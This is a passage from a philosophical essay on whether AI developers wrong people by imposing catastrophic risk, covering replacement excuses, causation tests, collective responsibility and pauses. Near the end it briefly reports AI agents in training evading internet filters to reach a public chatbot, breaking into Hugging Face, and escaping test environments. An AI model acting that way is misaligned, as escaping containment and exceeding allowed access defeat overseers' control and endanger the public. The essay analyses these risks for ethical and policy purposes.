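Such a calculation can justify the risk only if the developer can't provide the same benefits more safely. If it can provide them a little later with much less risk, the only benefit of taking the greater risk is that they arrive sooner. The developer also can't count the whole industry's benefits as its own. If a rival would produce the same cures three months later, the developer has brought them forward by only three months.

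Even if the total is favourable, the interests of old and young could conflict. An eighty-year-old has roughly a 5% chance of dying within a year, and a ten-year-old about 0.01%. If AI would halve both figures, waiting a year for it would leave the older person's risk 2.5 percentage points higher than it could have been, and the child's 0.005 points higher. If waiting also removes the 0.5% risk of catastrophe, the child gains a hundred times what he loses, while the older person loses five times what he gains. A utilitarian would add these gains and losses together. A believer in negative rights could side with the child, on the grounds that the older person has a right not to be endangered by others but no right to have them hurry to invent medicines for him.

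Within Nozick's theory, the defender might argue that AI's benefits compensate people in advance. If a developer's products benefited each person more than the risk harmed them, nobody would be worse off overall. Asking eight billion people for permission would be very expensive, and Nozick thought that such expense sometimes allows people to cross boundaries first and compensate the victims afterwards. But he did not extend this permission to acts that cause general fear, and many people already fear an AI catastrophe.

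## Is a developer excused if others would take the same risk?

A developer that can't show that its benefits outweigh its risk can instead argue that if it stopped, somebody less careful would take its place. This argument was common in 2026. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* that people at the leading companies increasingly thought they could not safely slow down on their own. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said much the same about the whole country: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

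The argument that others would take the same risk combines three separate claims: that the developer makes no difference to the total risk, that it makes the total lower than it would otherwise be, and that it therefore wrongs nobody. The first two contradict each other, so the developer can rely on only one of them. Both are predictions about what other companies would do, and neither settles the moral question of whether the developer wrongs anybody.

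### Would the risk be there anyway?

Suppose five developers each have an independent 0.5% risk of causing a catastrophe, for a total of 2.5%. If one closes and nothing else changes, the total falls to 2.0%, even though the other four still impose the same risk as the one that closed. For the closure to make no difference, each of the four would have to raise its own risk by a quarter, to about 0.63%, or a newcomer would have to add a risk of 0.5%. If they added more than that, the closure would have increased the total risk.

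If one company closed, its rivals might create more risk, because they could take on its engineers, customers and computers, and those with more money could train larger models sooner. But a rival's model doesn't become more dangerous just because more people pay for it, and with one competitor fewer, the remaining companies might feel able to slow down. Much depends on how valuable it is to be first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, argued that competition could lead companies to spend too little on safety, but only if the first company to build a system gains a good deal by it. In some industries, latecomers do better because they can copy the leader's research. If AI is like that, rivals have less reason to speed up when a competitor closes.

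Whether a developer is excused also depends on the danger. If a rival has already released a model that will help anyone make a biological weapon, a second such model adds little risk, because terrorists can already use the first. But if the danger is that a system escapes its makers' control, each new system is another chance for that to happen.

Anthropic goes further and claims that its participation improves things. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls the strategy a "Race to the Top", which means "showing by example that responsible practices are possible" and using market forces to spread them. For example, he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and he says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the recruiting example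 but replied that Anthropic's participation also induces others to race towards superintelligence, and that a company can set a good example from second place. If he is right, Anthropic causes some of its rivals' haste and can't treat it as fixed.

Two rivals can also each use the other as an excuse. OpenAI may be right that Anthropic would carry on without it, and Anthropic may be right about OpenAI, although the risk from both would disappear if both stopped. (Derek Parfit proposed judging sets of acts, as well as single acts, partly because of cases like this.)

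### Two tests of causation

Lawyers usually use the but-for test to decide whether an act caused a harm. The test asks whether the harm would have happened without the act. It works well for most accidents, and it would also work for most catastrophes if developers' risks were small and independent. If two developers each had a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that both would cause one is 1 in 40,000. If a catastrophe occurred, the chance that both developers' systems were to blame would be only about 1 in 400.

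The but-for test fails in that remaining case. Suppose two developers release equally dangerous systems, and both systems strike at the same moment, each with enough force to kill everyone. If either developer had not released its system, everyone would still have died because of the other's. The test therefore implies that neither developer caused the deaths, even though nobody would have died if neither had released a system.

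The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the NESS test, which avoids this result. Under this test, an act is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set of conditions that were actually present. One set that is enough to produce the deaths includes A's release, the vulnerable computers and the lack of defenses, but not B's release. Without A's release, the rest of that set is not enough. A's release is therefore a cause, and the same reasoning shows that B's is one too.

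The two tests also disagree in other cases:

| What happens | Causes on the but-for test | Causes on the NESS test |
|---|---|---|
| A's and B's systems strike together, and either would have been enough | Neither | Both |
| A's system kills everyone, and B would have built an equally deadly one if A had not | None | A |
| Ten developers' systems overwhelm defenses that could have coped with seven | None of the ten | All ten |

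The second row covers the replacement argument. B never built its system, so that system was not among the conditions actually present. A therefore can't point to it to deny having killed anyone, which seems right.

In the last row, each developer's system is a necessary element of some set of eight that would have been enough. But that set includes seven other people's systems, so a rights theorist who accepts claim (1) can't use the NESS test to blame any of the ten developers, or the households in the smoky valley. The test also counts very small contributions as causes. If some set of fires falls just short of being deadly, a single candle could complete it and would then be a cause of death. Few people would say that whoever lit the candle had violated the victims' rights.

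Both tests apply only to harm that has already happened. If a developer's systems never cause a catastrophe, the developer has caused no deaths on either test, however great its stand-alone risk was. The tests can therefore defeat the excuse that everyone would have died anyway, but they don't show that taking the risk was wrong.

### When nobody can tell who did it

Courts have decided cases in which several people separately created a danger and the victim could not prove which of them had hurt him. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a companion at the same time, and a pellet from one of the guns hit him in the eye. He could not show that either hunter was more likely than not to have fired it. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that he had not fired the shot. Neither could, so both were liable for the whole injury.

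*Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) involved far more defendants. About two hundred companies had made DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage and that caused cancer in some of their daughters. Decades later, a daughter usually couldn't find out whose pills her mother had taken. The same court allowed her to sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug, and made each pay in proportion to its market share unless it could show that it hadn't made the pills her mother took.

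Handfield and Pisciotta, in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, explained that the ordinary rule is flawed in such cases because requiring the victim to identify the person who hurt him lets a wrongdoer benefit from having another wrongdoer nearby. They defended McCarthy's idea that people may owe compensation for imposing risks. One version makes each person pay in proportion to his contribution to the total risk the victim faced. For example, if an AI system of unknown origin did $90 billion of damage, and it was twice as likely to have come from B as from A, B would pay $60 billion and A $30 billion.

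Rothbard would have let both hunters go, because he demanded proof beyond reasonable doubt against each defendant. In *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution*, he held that even a 51% probability of guilt was not enough. He thought it better to let an aggressor escape than to use force against an innocent man.

Rothbard argued that each member of a gang should be liable for all the damage, because otherwise a criminal could "dilute his own liability in advance by simply adding more criminals". But independent AI developers could still escape liability if nobody could trace a disaster to one of them.

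Rothbard's position doesn't support the replacement argument, however. He wanted a plain notion of cause, of the form "A hit B", and praised the legal scholar Richard Epstein's critique of but-for tests. On this notion, if A hit B, it doesn't matter that C was about to hit B too. A developer proven to have caused a disaster would therefore have to pay, even if a rival would soon have caused the same one.

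In both California cases, the court excused the victims from proving who had caused the injury, but they still had to show that the defendants had done something wrong. The hunters had fired carelessly, and the plaintiff in *Sindell* alleged that the drug companies had been negligent. A developer can therefore accept both decisions and still deny that a 0.5% risk wrongs anyone.

### Does a substitute excuse anyone?

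A hired killer can't defend himself by saying that his client had a second killer waiting. The victim has a separate claim against each killer, and the second's willingness to kill doesn't cancel the claim against the first, even if the second would have been crueler. In Nozick's example, a sheriff may not frame an innocent man even if a mob will otherwise do something worse, and the hired killer has less excuse than the sheriff.

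Bernard Williams gave an example closer to AI. George, a chemist who needs work, hears of a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses the job, it will go to another chemist who will pursue the research with much more zeal. A utilitarian would probably tell George to take the job. Williams thought this advice ignored the idea that we are each specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do.

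If imposing a risk violates someone's rights, the fact that others would take the same risk doesn't excuse a developer, just as it doesn't excuse a murderer that someone else would have killed the victim. This holds even though most risks, unlike killings, never hurt anyone. A man who plays Russian roulette on his sleeping neighbour is not excused because his brother would have done the same. Rothbard would say that the risk violates nobody's rights, in which case the developer doesn't need an excuse.

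The developer might reply that nobody is worse off because of what it does. If a rival would have imposed the same risk, the developer seems to owe nothing by Nozick's standard of compensation. But the rival can say the same, so people could face two willing risk-takers and have a claim against neither. Handfield and Pisciotta described a better starting point, taken from the law of negligence. It compares the actual risk with the risk if nobody were careless, and attributes the difference to those who are. The developer then can't use its rival's carelessness to argue that its own makes nobody worse off.

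On McCarthy's view, it doesn't help the developer either to argue that a rival would create the same risk anyway, because the rival would presumably provide the same benefits too. If so, the only difference the developer makes is that it collects the profits instead of the rival.

A developer's claim that it reduces the risk is more promising. Unlike the sheriff, who sacrifices one man to protect others, a careful developer would be protecting the same people it endangers. Suppose everyone's chance of dying in a catastrophe is 2.5% if the developer stays and 3% if it leaves. Each person is better off if it stays, and might well agree to that if asked. Surgeons similarly operate on unconscious patients who would probably agree if they could be asked.

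A surgeon may operate without consent on a patient who can't answer, but the public can answer, and many people want the companies to stop. A killer also wrongs his victim even if a crueler killer would otherwise have taken his place, so a developer may wrong people even if its replacement would be worse for them. At the very least, a developer that relied on this defense would need good evidence about its likely replacement. It would also have to make its own systems as safe as it could without losing its good influence, because a rival's recklessness doesn't justify avoidable risks.

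### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some companies have written a form of the replacement argument into their own rules. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a section called "Marginal risk" covers the possibility that another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower its own requirements, but only if:

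- it judges that doing so "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- it publicly acknowledges the change;
- it keeps its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer" and shares information to back this up.

The clause drew criticism when OpenAI published this version of the framework in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI was still applying the framework in September 2026, when it announced that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability (*Path to Astra*). By then it was also working on new rules for training. Anthropic's policy also depends on what rivals do, since the company won't promise to follow all its recommendations for the industry if other developers don't.

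OpenAI's reasoning is fairly strong when the danger is misuse and criminals can already use the rival's model. But the framework also covers models that might cause severe harm on their own, and a rival's uncontrolled system is no reason for a developer to relax control over its own.

The requirement to stay ahead of the rival prevents two companies that both follow it from undercutting each other in turn, but it would still let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else. Suppose nine developers each have a 0.5% risk and a tenth has a 2% risk, for a combined risk of 6.3%. If the nine relaxed their safeguards until each had a 1.9% risk, all of them would still be more careful than the tenth, but the combined risk would be 17.5%. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI doesn't say how large an increase is "meaningful".

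Suppose a company counts an increase in risk as meaningful only if it is more than a tenth of the current total. If the total is 1%, one release may raise it to 1.1%, and the next company's release may then raise it to 1.21%. If every release adds the maximum allowed, the total is 2.6% after ten releases and 10.8% after twenty-five, though nobody has broken the rule. The allowed increase grows with the total, so the tenth release may add more than twice as much risk as the first. If each release could add only a tenth of the original 1%, the total after ten would be 2%, which is better, but the rule would still set no limit on the total.

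The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses comparisons more cautiously. Signatories must judge whether each model's risks are acceptable by criteria they set in advance. They can skip some outside testing if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but the reference model's own risks must be acceptable. A reckless release by a rival therefore doesn't lower the standard. But each company still assesses its own models, so many companies could each find their risks acceptable while the total risk kept rising.

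### When one developer stops

In September 2026, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models without waiting for its rivals. On September 20, an AI agent in training found a gap in the filters meant to keep it off the live internet and used it to reach a public chatbot. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company ended that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. It resumed on October 1. This was its second pause in three months. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, describes a two-week halt to some training after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face.

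OpenAI began the September pause because it had wrongly assumed that the model couldn't reach the internet. That reason didn't depend on what others might do. Evidently, a company can stop for a while because of its own stand-alone risk, even in a race.

The pause was limited, though. ChatGPT and OpenAI's other public services kept running, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. The pause also lasted only eleven days. If a 0.5% risk were spread evenly over five years, removing all of it for eleven days would lower the total by about 0.003 percentage points.

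A pause does much more good if the company uses it to fix something. Suppose the repairs halved OpenAI's risk, from 0.5% to 0.25%. With four other developers at 0.5% each, the total would fall from 2.5% to 2.2%. To cancel this improvement, the other four would each have to raise their risk to about 0.56%. There is little sign that they used those eleven days to speed up their work. Anthropic, whose models had also escaped from test environments, had moved about 150 engineers to security and reliability work and paused its less essential training. But we can't tell from such a short pause what rivals would do during a long one.

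A longer pause by one company would be a harder test. A contributor to the forum discussion *AI pause will likely backfire* argued that such a pause would do little to stop the race and would help "the least responsible actors" most. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have wanted other labs to pause too. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that he had talked to staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals.

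Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defended a compromise in which one company pauses first and resumes if the others don't follow. During the pause, its researchers would work on alignment and products. The compromise limits what the company can lose, which Askell and colleagues had identified as one condition that makes cooperation more likely. It also tests whether rivals would follow, rather than relying on a guess, although Irving acknowledged that the results could be ambiguous and that companies rarely act on such evidence.

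Someone who cares only about the total risk could accept Irving's plan, including the decision to resume. A rights theorist would first have to ask whether the risk the company itself imposes violates anyone's rights. If it does, people had a claim against the company before the pause and still have it when rivals refuse to stop.

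## Can developers violate rights together when none does so alone?

Some dangers may arise only when several developers act at once. In the earlier monitoring example, the world can monitor seven developers' systems but not eight. With ten developers, there is a 4% chance that everyone dies, yet each one's stand-alone risk and increment are both zero, so none of them seems to wrong anybody. Anyone who thinks people may still stop some of them has to reject claim (1), which requires us to judge each act separately.

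### Brennan's clean hands principle

The libertarian philosopher Jason Brennan rejected this way of judging acts in *A libertarian case for mandatory vaccination* (Brennan, 2016), where he defended forcing people to accept safe and effective vaccines against serious diseases. Vaccines also protect people who haven't had them, because a germ dies out when too few people can catch it. Because of this herd immunity, one refusal in a well-vaccinated country endangers almost nobody. But if many people refuse, outbreaks return, and usually nobody can tell whose refusal caused whose illness.

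Brennan considered arguing that preventing a disaster can justify infringing rights, but he thought recent American outbreaks weren't bad enough. The argument is more promising for AI, since extinction would be a disaster by any standard. However, it implies that restraining developers would still infringe their rights, though for a good reason, whereas Brennan wanted to show that the people being restrained had no right to do what they were doing.

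Brennan imagines ten marksmen about to shoot an innocent child. Their bullets will strike at the same moment, and any one of them would kill. They invite you to fire an eleventh. The child will die whatever you do, yet most people think it would be wrong to fire and that a bystander may use force to stop you. Brennan explains this with the clean hands principle, that one must not take part in collectively imposing unjust harm or risk. Others may sometimes enforce this duty, even against someone whose part makes no difference.

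To show that the principle covers risk, Brennan has the marksmen roll ten ten-sided dice and shoot only if the total is exactly 21. The chance is about 1 in 60,000, but it still seems wrong to join them. In a case closer to vaccination, private astronauts visit an unexplored planet and drink the water without purifying it. When they get home, they refuse quarantine, and some go to Disneyland while others take their children to school. They have no good reason for skipping the precautions, and nobody else gains from the risk.

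Brennan did not want to forbid driving as well, so he adopted Hansson's test of a fair system that benefits those at risk.

He also argued that libertarians need the clean hands principle. In his example, fascists shut down a libertarian website by having a team of censors act simultaneously, so that no single censor makes a difference. If people do wrong only when they make a difference, libertarians can't object to any of the censors. Rabinowitz's factory owner escaped objection in much the same way by selling his factories to separate buyers.

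### Blunden's rival principle

Blunden (2018), in *Libertarianism and Collective Action*, replied that the firing squad doesn't support Brennan's principle. Each bullet would be enough to kill the child, so a libertarian can condemn every marksman with a simpler rule, which Blunden called the individual sufficiency principle. Under this rule, a person must not do something that is sufficient to cause harm, and others may sometimes force him not to. The rule concerns only one marksman and the child. It doesn't apply to someone who refuses a vaccine, because one refusal is neither necessary nor sufficient for an outbreak.

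The rule also handles the fascist case if each censor could have shut down the website alone. If none could, a libertarian can still object to the censors' shared plan to do harm, which people who refuse vaccines don't have.

Blunden therefore built a case without either feature. Many programmers enjoy sending harmless parcels of code to other people's websites. Nobody directs them and nobody wants to do damage, but once enough parcels reach the same site, they may harm it. If it is wrong to send one more parcel, Brennan's principle can explain why and the sufficiency principle can't. A stubborn libertarian might call every parcel a trespass, since the sender has no permission to touch the site. Blunden answered that this would also forbid a garden bonfire whose harmless smoke drifts next door. (Torpman, who counted even undetectable emissions as boundary crossings, might accept that.)

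The ten developers in the monitoring example resemble these programmers. A developer who poses a risk alone is more like someone who leaves a bomb in the street that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of exploding. Blunden thought one such bomb was enough to impose a risk. A 0.5% chance of catastrophe is fifty times as high, and the catastrophe would kill everyone. A libertarian who objects to the bomb can object to this developer without mentioning any other. The libertarian needs Brennan's principle only if the danger comes from several developers in combination, or if each developer's separate risk is too small to violate a right.

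Blunden accepted Brennan's principle only for cases where enough people take part to create a harm or a risk of harm, because libertarians allow force only to prevent these. In *Getting libertarians on board with mandatory vaccination* (2018), he applied this to measles. To stop the disease spreading, 95% of people need two doses of vaccine. In Italy, France, Greece and Romania, no more than 84% had received them in 2016, and France alone reported 596 cases in April 2018. Blunden thought a libertarian should support compulsory vaccination in such countries, but only until enough people were immune.

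He was less clear about when compulsion may begin. In one place he required the vaccination rate to have fallen past the threshold, and in another he allowed force when the rate was approaching it. The difference matters little for measles, because a government can vaccinate more people after an outbreak, but it matters much more for AI. If the 4% risk were spread evenly over five years, waiting a year after the eighth developer appeared would expose everyone to a 0.8% chance of death. People might also learn that seven was the limit only after they had lost track of a dangerous system.

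### Does the principle forbid too much?

Bernstein agreed that simpler libertarian arguments for compulsory vaccination fail, such as the argument that unvaccinated people violate others' rights by exposing them to risk. Cars and guns expose people to greater risks, and libertarians defend the right to own both. One person's refusal to be vaccinated also adds so little risk that it hardly seems to violate anyone's rights. Brennan's principle avoids both difficulties, but Bernstein thought it led to two new ones.

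In *The case against libertarian arguments for compulsory vaccination* (2017), Bernstein objected that Brennan's test for acceptable risk depends on whether people end up better off. Libertarians don't let the state restrict liberty to promote welfare, so he thought Brennan had slipped into classical liberalism, a less strict view. The objection is partly unfair, because Hansson's test requires a benefit to each person at risk and doesn't allow one person's gain to outweigh another's loss. It would also apply to Nozick, who thought a society should permit pollution if its benefits exceed its costs.

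Bernstein also objected that the principle would justify far more than vaccination. His example, in *The Implications of Libertarianism for Compulsory Vaccination* (2017), was cars that waste fuel. Each does negligible damage to the environment, but together they do a great deal. If the government may stop people from contributing to collective risks, it may forbid them to buy or sell these cars, and libertarians strongly oppose that kind of interference.

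A restriction on frontier developers would affect a handful of companies, so it would take away much less liberty than a ban on millions of cars. But anyone who uses Brennan's principle against the companies still has to explain why it doesn't also apply to the cars. Brennan could limit the principle to very grave risks, but he would then have to say how grave, which is a problem Nozick could not solve.

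Yeh objected that Brennan's principle offers no way to weigh one collective risk against another, which is a problem when every option contributes to some danger. Suppose a developer that publishes its models' weights adds to the risk that criminals will misuse them, and one that keeps them secret adds to the risk that a few companies will gain too much power. People would need some other method to compare the two dangers. Brennan's principle would imply only that a developer can't excuse its contribution to the worse one by pointing out that it is small.

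### Parfit's harmless torturers

Derek Parfit reached a conclusion like Brennan's without starting from libertarian ideas. Suppose X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Because Y also shoots, X makes the victim no worse off, and the same is true of Y. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) thought it absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly. He proposed that an act that harms nobody may still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people.

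His most famous example avoids Blunden's objection, because no single act is enough to do serious harm. In the "Bad Old Days", each of a thousand torturers had his own victim and turned a switch a thousand times. The victim couldn't feel any one turn make a difference, but ended up in severe pain. Now each torturer presses a button that turns the switch once for every victim. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Surely the torturers are still doing wrong. Similar questions arise in real cases. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, pointed to the many people who suffered slight and allegedly imperceptible harm after the disasters at Chernobyl and Bhopal.

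Parfit considered two explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. Each may add a tiny amount of pain to each of a thousand victims, which adds up to as much as he used to inflict on one. Or each may act wrongly because of what the torturers do together. To separate these explanations, Parfit imagined that only one torturer comes to work. Natural causes have already put the victims in as much pain as five hundred turns of the switch would, and he presses his button as usual. Many people think he does nothing wrong. If they are right, the tiny amounts of pain can't explain why the torturers act wrongly on ordinary days. Parfit was inclined to condemn the lone torturer too, but he chose to rely on what groups do because fewer people would dispute that explanation.

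Parfit then had to say who belongs to the group. If X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the man X and Y shot would have lived, but Astaire had nothing to do with the shooting. Parfit therefore counted only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. This test works for X and Y but not for the ten developers. Three would have to leave to bring the number down to seven, and they could be any three, so there are 120 smallest groups. Parfit saw that his test fails in cases like this and turned to what each person knows. Roughly, someone acts wrongly if he joins in knowing that enough others will do the same to cause suffering.

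Four years later, Parfit changed his mind. In a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he argued that we never need to appeal to what people do together. If we consider only what actually happened, X and Y together acted wrongly but neither did so individually. Whether either deserves blame depends instead on what that person intended and had reason to believe.

The draft also has a new version of the lone torturer. A torturer lets his visiting nephew try the machine, telling him that lightning has already half-primed it. If the uncle is lying, and five hundred other torturers have in fact pressed their buttons, the lie makes no difference to the victims. Parfit thought the objection to pressing the button was the same in both cases. Similarly, a developer that adds half a percentage point to everyone's risk of death does the same thing to them whether the rest of the risk comes from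 nine rivals or from asteroids.

This is a good reason to judge each developer by its increment when it has one, but in the monitoring example no developer does. On Parfit's later view, each should still stop if there is any chance that enough others will, as long as it gives up nothing by stopping. But closing an AI company means giving up a great deal, so each developer would have to weigh that loss against the chance that two others would also leave.

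### Do rights explain what each person must do?

Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, gave a general account of such cases. A harm is essentially aggregative if it results from many uncoordinated acts and is worse than the sum of the wrongful harm that each act does on its own. She described three kinds:

- **Threshold cases.** The harm occurs when a total passes some level. Kahn thought climate change was a complicated example.
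- **Insignificant-difference cases.** Large changes matter but small ones don't, as with the torturers. Kahn suggested that dangerous levels of risk in financial markets may be another example.
- **Compound cases.** Different kinds of act combine. For instance, zoning decisions, landlords' policies and the choices of businesses can together leave working-class single mothers vulnerable to homelessness.

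The monitoring example is a threshold case. AI could also produce a compound case if one company built a model that could design a virus, another sold computing power without asking questions, and a third ran a laboratory that carried out orders automatically. Ten developers with independent risks of 0.5% fit the definition only if those risks are permissible. If each risk is wrongful, the combined risk of 4.9% is no worse than the individual wrongs added together.

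Kahn thought these cases reveal a gap between what people should be protected against and what anyone has a duty to do. Somebody seems to have done wrong, but each person has apparently met all his duties.

Galvin and Harris (2014) argued in *Individual Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Climate Change* that rights can't explain why individuals would be morally responsible for climate change. They accepted that climate change threatens people's rights to life, health and subsistence. But they held that someone violates a right only if he is causally responsible for its loss, and that a man who drives to a coffee shop makes climate change no worse. The philosopher Thomas Pogge had argued that people can also violate rights through the institutions they impose on others. Galvin and Harris replied that most citizens have hardly any influence on their governments, citing research which found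 that policy follows the preferences of rich Americans when they disagree with everyone else.

Galvin and Harris then asked whether citizens might be responsible as a group. If so, the responsibility must be divided among them. Equal shares would be unjust, like punishing a mafia gang's bartender as severely as its killers. Shares based on contribution would let off most citizens, because each contributes next to nothing. Either way, they concluded, rights don't explain what any one person must do.

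Their argument is weaker in the case of frontier developers. A company that spends billions of dollars on a model is not like a man driving to a coffee shop, and it has far more political influence than a voter. But the problem of dividing responsibility returns in the monitoring example. If a developer's contribution is the risk it adds to what the others create, all ten developers have contributed nothing, and nobody is responsible for the 4% risk. But contribution can also depend on what each party did, which is why the bartender bears less responsibility than a killer, even if the gang could easily have replaced either of them. In the same way, one could measure each developer's contribution by how many powerful systems it runs.

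### Nozick on water holes

Nozick himself held that what other people have done can limit what an owner may do. Locke argued that a person can come to own an unowned thing by mixing his labour with it, provided that he leaves "enough and as good" for others. Philosophers call this condition the Lockean proviso.

One argument seems to show that if land ever runs out, the proviso rules out all ownership of it. Suppose Z is the first person to find that no land is left to claim. Y, who took the last plot, made Z worse off, so Y broke the proviso. But then X, who took the plot before that, left Y with nothing he could rightfully take, so X broke it too. The same reasoning applies to the person before X, and so on back to A, who took the first plot.

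Nozick answered by distinguishing two ways in which taking a plot can make others worse off. They may lose the chance to own it, or lose the use of something they had been free to use. If the proviso rules out only the second kind of loss, Y can take the last plot as long as Z still has enough land to use as before. Y has then done nothing wrong, so we can't argue back from Y to A.

Even with this weaker proviso, whether someone may take a thing depends on how much others have taken. Nobody can complain if you take a grain of sand from Coney Island, because there is plenty left. The proviso also still applies after someone owns a thing. If every water hole in a desert dries up except one, its owner may not charge whatever he likes, even though the drought wasn't his fault. Owners also may not use their property, "in coordination with others or independently of them", in a way that makes people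 worse off than a certain baseline. Nozick held that if one person gradually buys up all the drinking water, the original acquisition and the later purchases together violate the proviso, even though the original acquisition alone did not.

The quoted phrase doesn't prove that separate owners can break the proviso together, because "independently" may just mean that an owner acts alone. But the water hole example shows that an owner's rights over his property can shrink because of events he didn't cause. As Rabinowitz noticed, this is hard to reconcile with the independence principle.

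It would be convenient to extend the proviso to risk. Developers need chips, buildings and electricity, so restricting how they may use their property would also limit the danger they create. Nozick insisted that the proviso is part of an owner's rights from the start, rather than something that overrides those rights when a catastrophe must be averted. A restriction on this basis would therefore not infringe the developers' rights.

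However, the extension faces two obstacles. The proviso covers making people worse off only by depriving them of things they could otherwise use. Nozick explicitly excluded the losses a seller suffers from a new competitor, and he didn't apply the proviso to dangers. One could reply that the capacity to handle a danger safely is itself a resource. The valley's air can safely absorb the smoke of only three hundred fires. Similarly, if the world can monitor only seven developers, an eighth would use up capacity that everyone had been relying on.

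The other obstacle is Nozick's baseline, which is how well off people would be if nobody owned anything. He admitted he hadn't worked out the details, but he thought this baseline was so low that owners would break the proviso only in a catastrophe. A 4% risk of death takes about 1.6 years off the life expectancy of someone with forty years left, and he would probably lose more than that in a world without private property. So the developers wouldn't break the proviso until the catastrophe happened, and then nobody would be left to enforce it. A critic could instead use a baseline with the same economy but no dangerous AI, though this would no longer be Nozick's proviso.

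The backward argument can also be made about risk. If the eighth developer makes AI too dangerous, one might blame the seventh for leaving it no room, then the sixth, and so on until nobody may build frontier AI at all. Nozick's answer works here too, because the seventh deprives the eighth of a business opportunity but doesn't make anyone less safe.

### What makes developers a set?

Anyone who thinks that a set of acts can violate rights has to say which acts belong to the set. Petersson, writing about Parfit, saw two main possibilities. An act may belong because of how it relates to the other acts, or because all the acts have some causal relation to the harm other than making a difference to it.

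AI developers' acts are most obviously related through shared methods and competition. Shared methods don't seem to be enough. If ten drivers have the same faulty brakes, each endangers pedestrians separately, and nobody would treat them as a group. Competition is a better candidate, because rivals respond to one another. In the earlier example, a race raised the total risk by almost a percentage point, which no developer would have done alone. But competition isn't necessary, since ten developers could overwhelm the world's ability to monitor them even if they weren't racing.

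A common effect, on the other hand, includes too many people. Chipmakers, power companies, investors and customers all contribute something to the danger from AI. The philosopher Elizabeth Cripps, who wrote about climate change, offered a way to narrow the group. Placani (2024), in *Individual Responsibility for Collective Climate Change Harms*, set out her conditions. People who have no organisation or common goal can be responsible together for a serious harm if:

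- they knew, or should have foreseen, that their acts would add up to it;
- they knew, or should have foreseen, that enough others were in a similar position;
- each could have avoided contributing at less than comparable cost to himself.

Cripps counted someone as a member only if he contributed more than a certain level, set so that no harm would result if everyone kept to it. Suppose that fifty companies each impose an independent risk of 0.1%, and that people have a right not to face a total risk above 1%. If every company kept its risk to 0.02%, the total would be about 1%. All fifty companies exceed that level and are therefore members, while a customer who asks a chatbot for a recipe is not.

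This is the best account of the set, because it requires both a common effect and knowledge of the others. Frontier developers satisfy the knowledge conditions more clearly than drivers or people who refuse vaccines. OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules that refer to the risks their rivals create. The third condition is also easy to meet, since losing a business does not compare to everyone's death. Shared methods and competition affect the size of the total risk, but developers can form a set without either.

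The right in question is a right against risk, and each person's chance of dying depends on all fifty companies, even if they work independently. Someone might object that independent developers do nothing together, because if one company's system kills everyone, the other forty-nine have killed nobody. That is true of the deaths, but all fifty still contributed to the risk.

A drawback of this account is that a company can become part of a harmful set without changing anything it does. If ten companies each pose a 0.1% risk, the total is only 1%, and none of them belongs to a harmful set. If forty more start up, the original ten become members. Claim (1) was supposed to protect people from this. The knowledge requirement reduces the problem, because a company becomes responsible only once it knows or should know about the others.

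### Who owes what?

A set of companies with no common organisation can't make decisions, so it can't have duties of its own. If the set violates a right, the victims' claims have to be against its members. A rights theorist could say that each person has a claim against every other person not to knowingly take part in imposing too great a total risk on them. Individuals still hold the claims and owe the duties. The theorist gives up only the idea that a person's duties never depend on what others independently do.

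It is less clear what each member must do. Placani imagined ten strangers holding on to straps in a subway car. Unknown to them, the straps pull on a rope around an innocent person's neck, and together the ten are strangling him, though no single strap makes a difference. Placani thought that once the passengers realise this, each should let go if able to. Cripps would have them organise a joint solution first, because one person letting go achieves so little.

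Letting go is plainly right on the train because it requires almost no sacrifice and can't do any harm. The choice is more complicated for developers. If three of the ten leave, the danger from too many systems disappears, so a duty on all ten to close would require more than the victims need. And in a race, a company that quits may cause the others to compete harder, in which case it would leave the set but increase the danger to the people it meant to protect.

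Kahn's answer allows for both problems. She thought people's main duty was to help create institutions that could prevent the harm reliably and fairly. When serious harm is imminent and such institutions would come too late, she thought people must also hold back if doing so could help. Ten companies can organise much more easily than a billion drivers, so a developer has little excuse for refusing to try.

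In the monitoring example, each developer must therefore help reduce the number of developers to seven, or the number of systems to what seven developers would run. Until they agree how, none of the ten can assume that it is one of the seven who may stay. A developer that cuts its own systems by three tenths and offers to sign an agreement has done its share. If the other nine refuse, the danger may remain, but people's complaint is then against the nine.

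## If the total must fall, which developers may be stopped?

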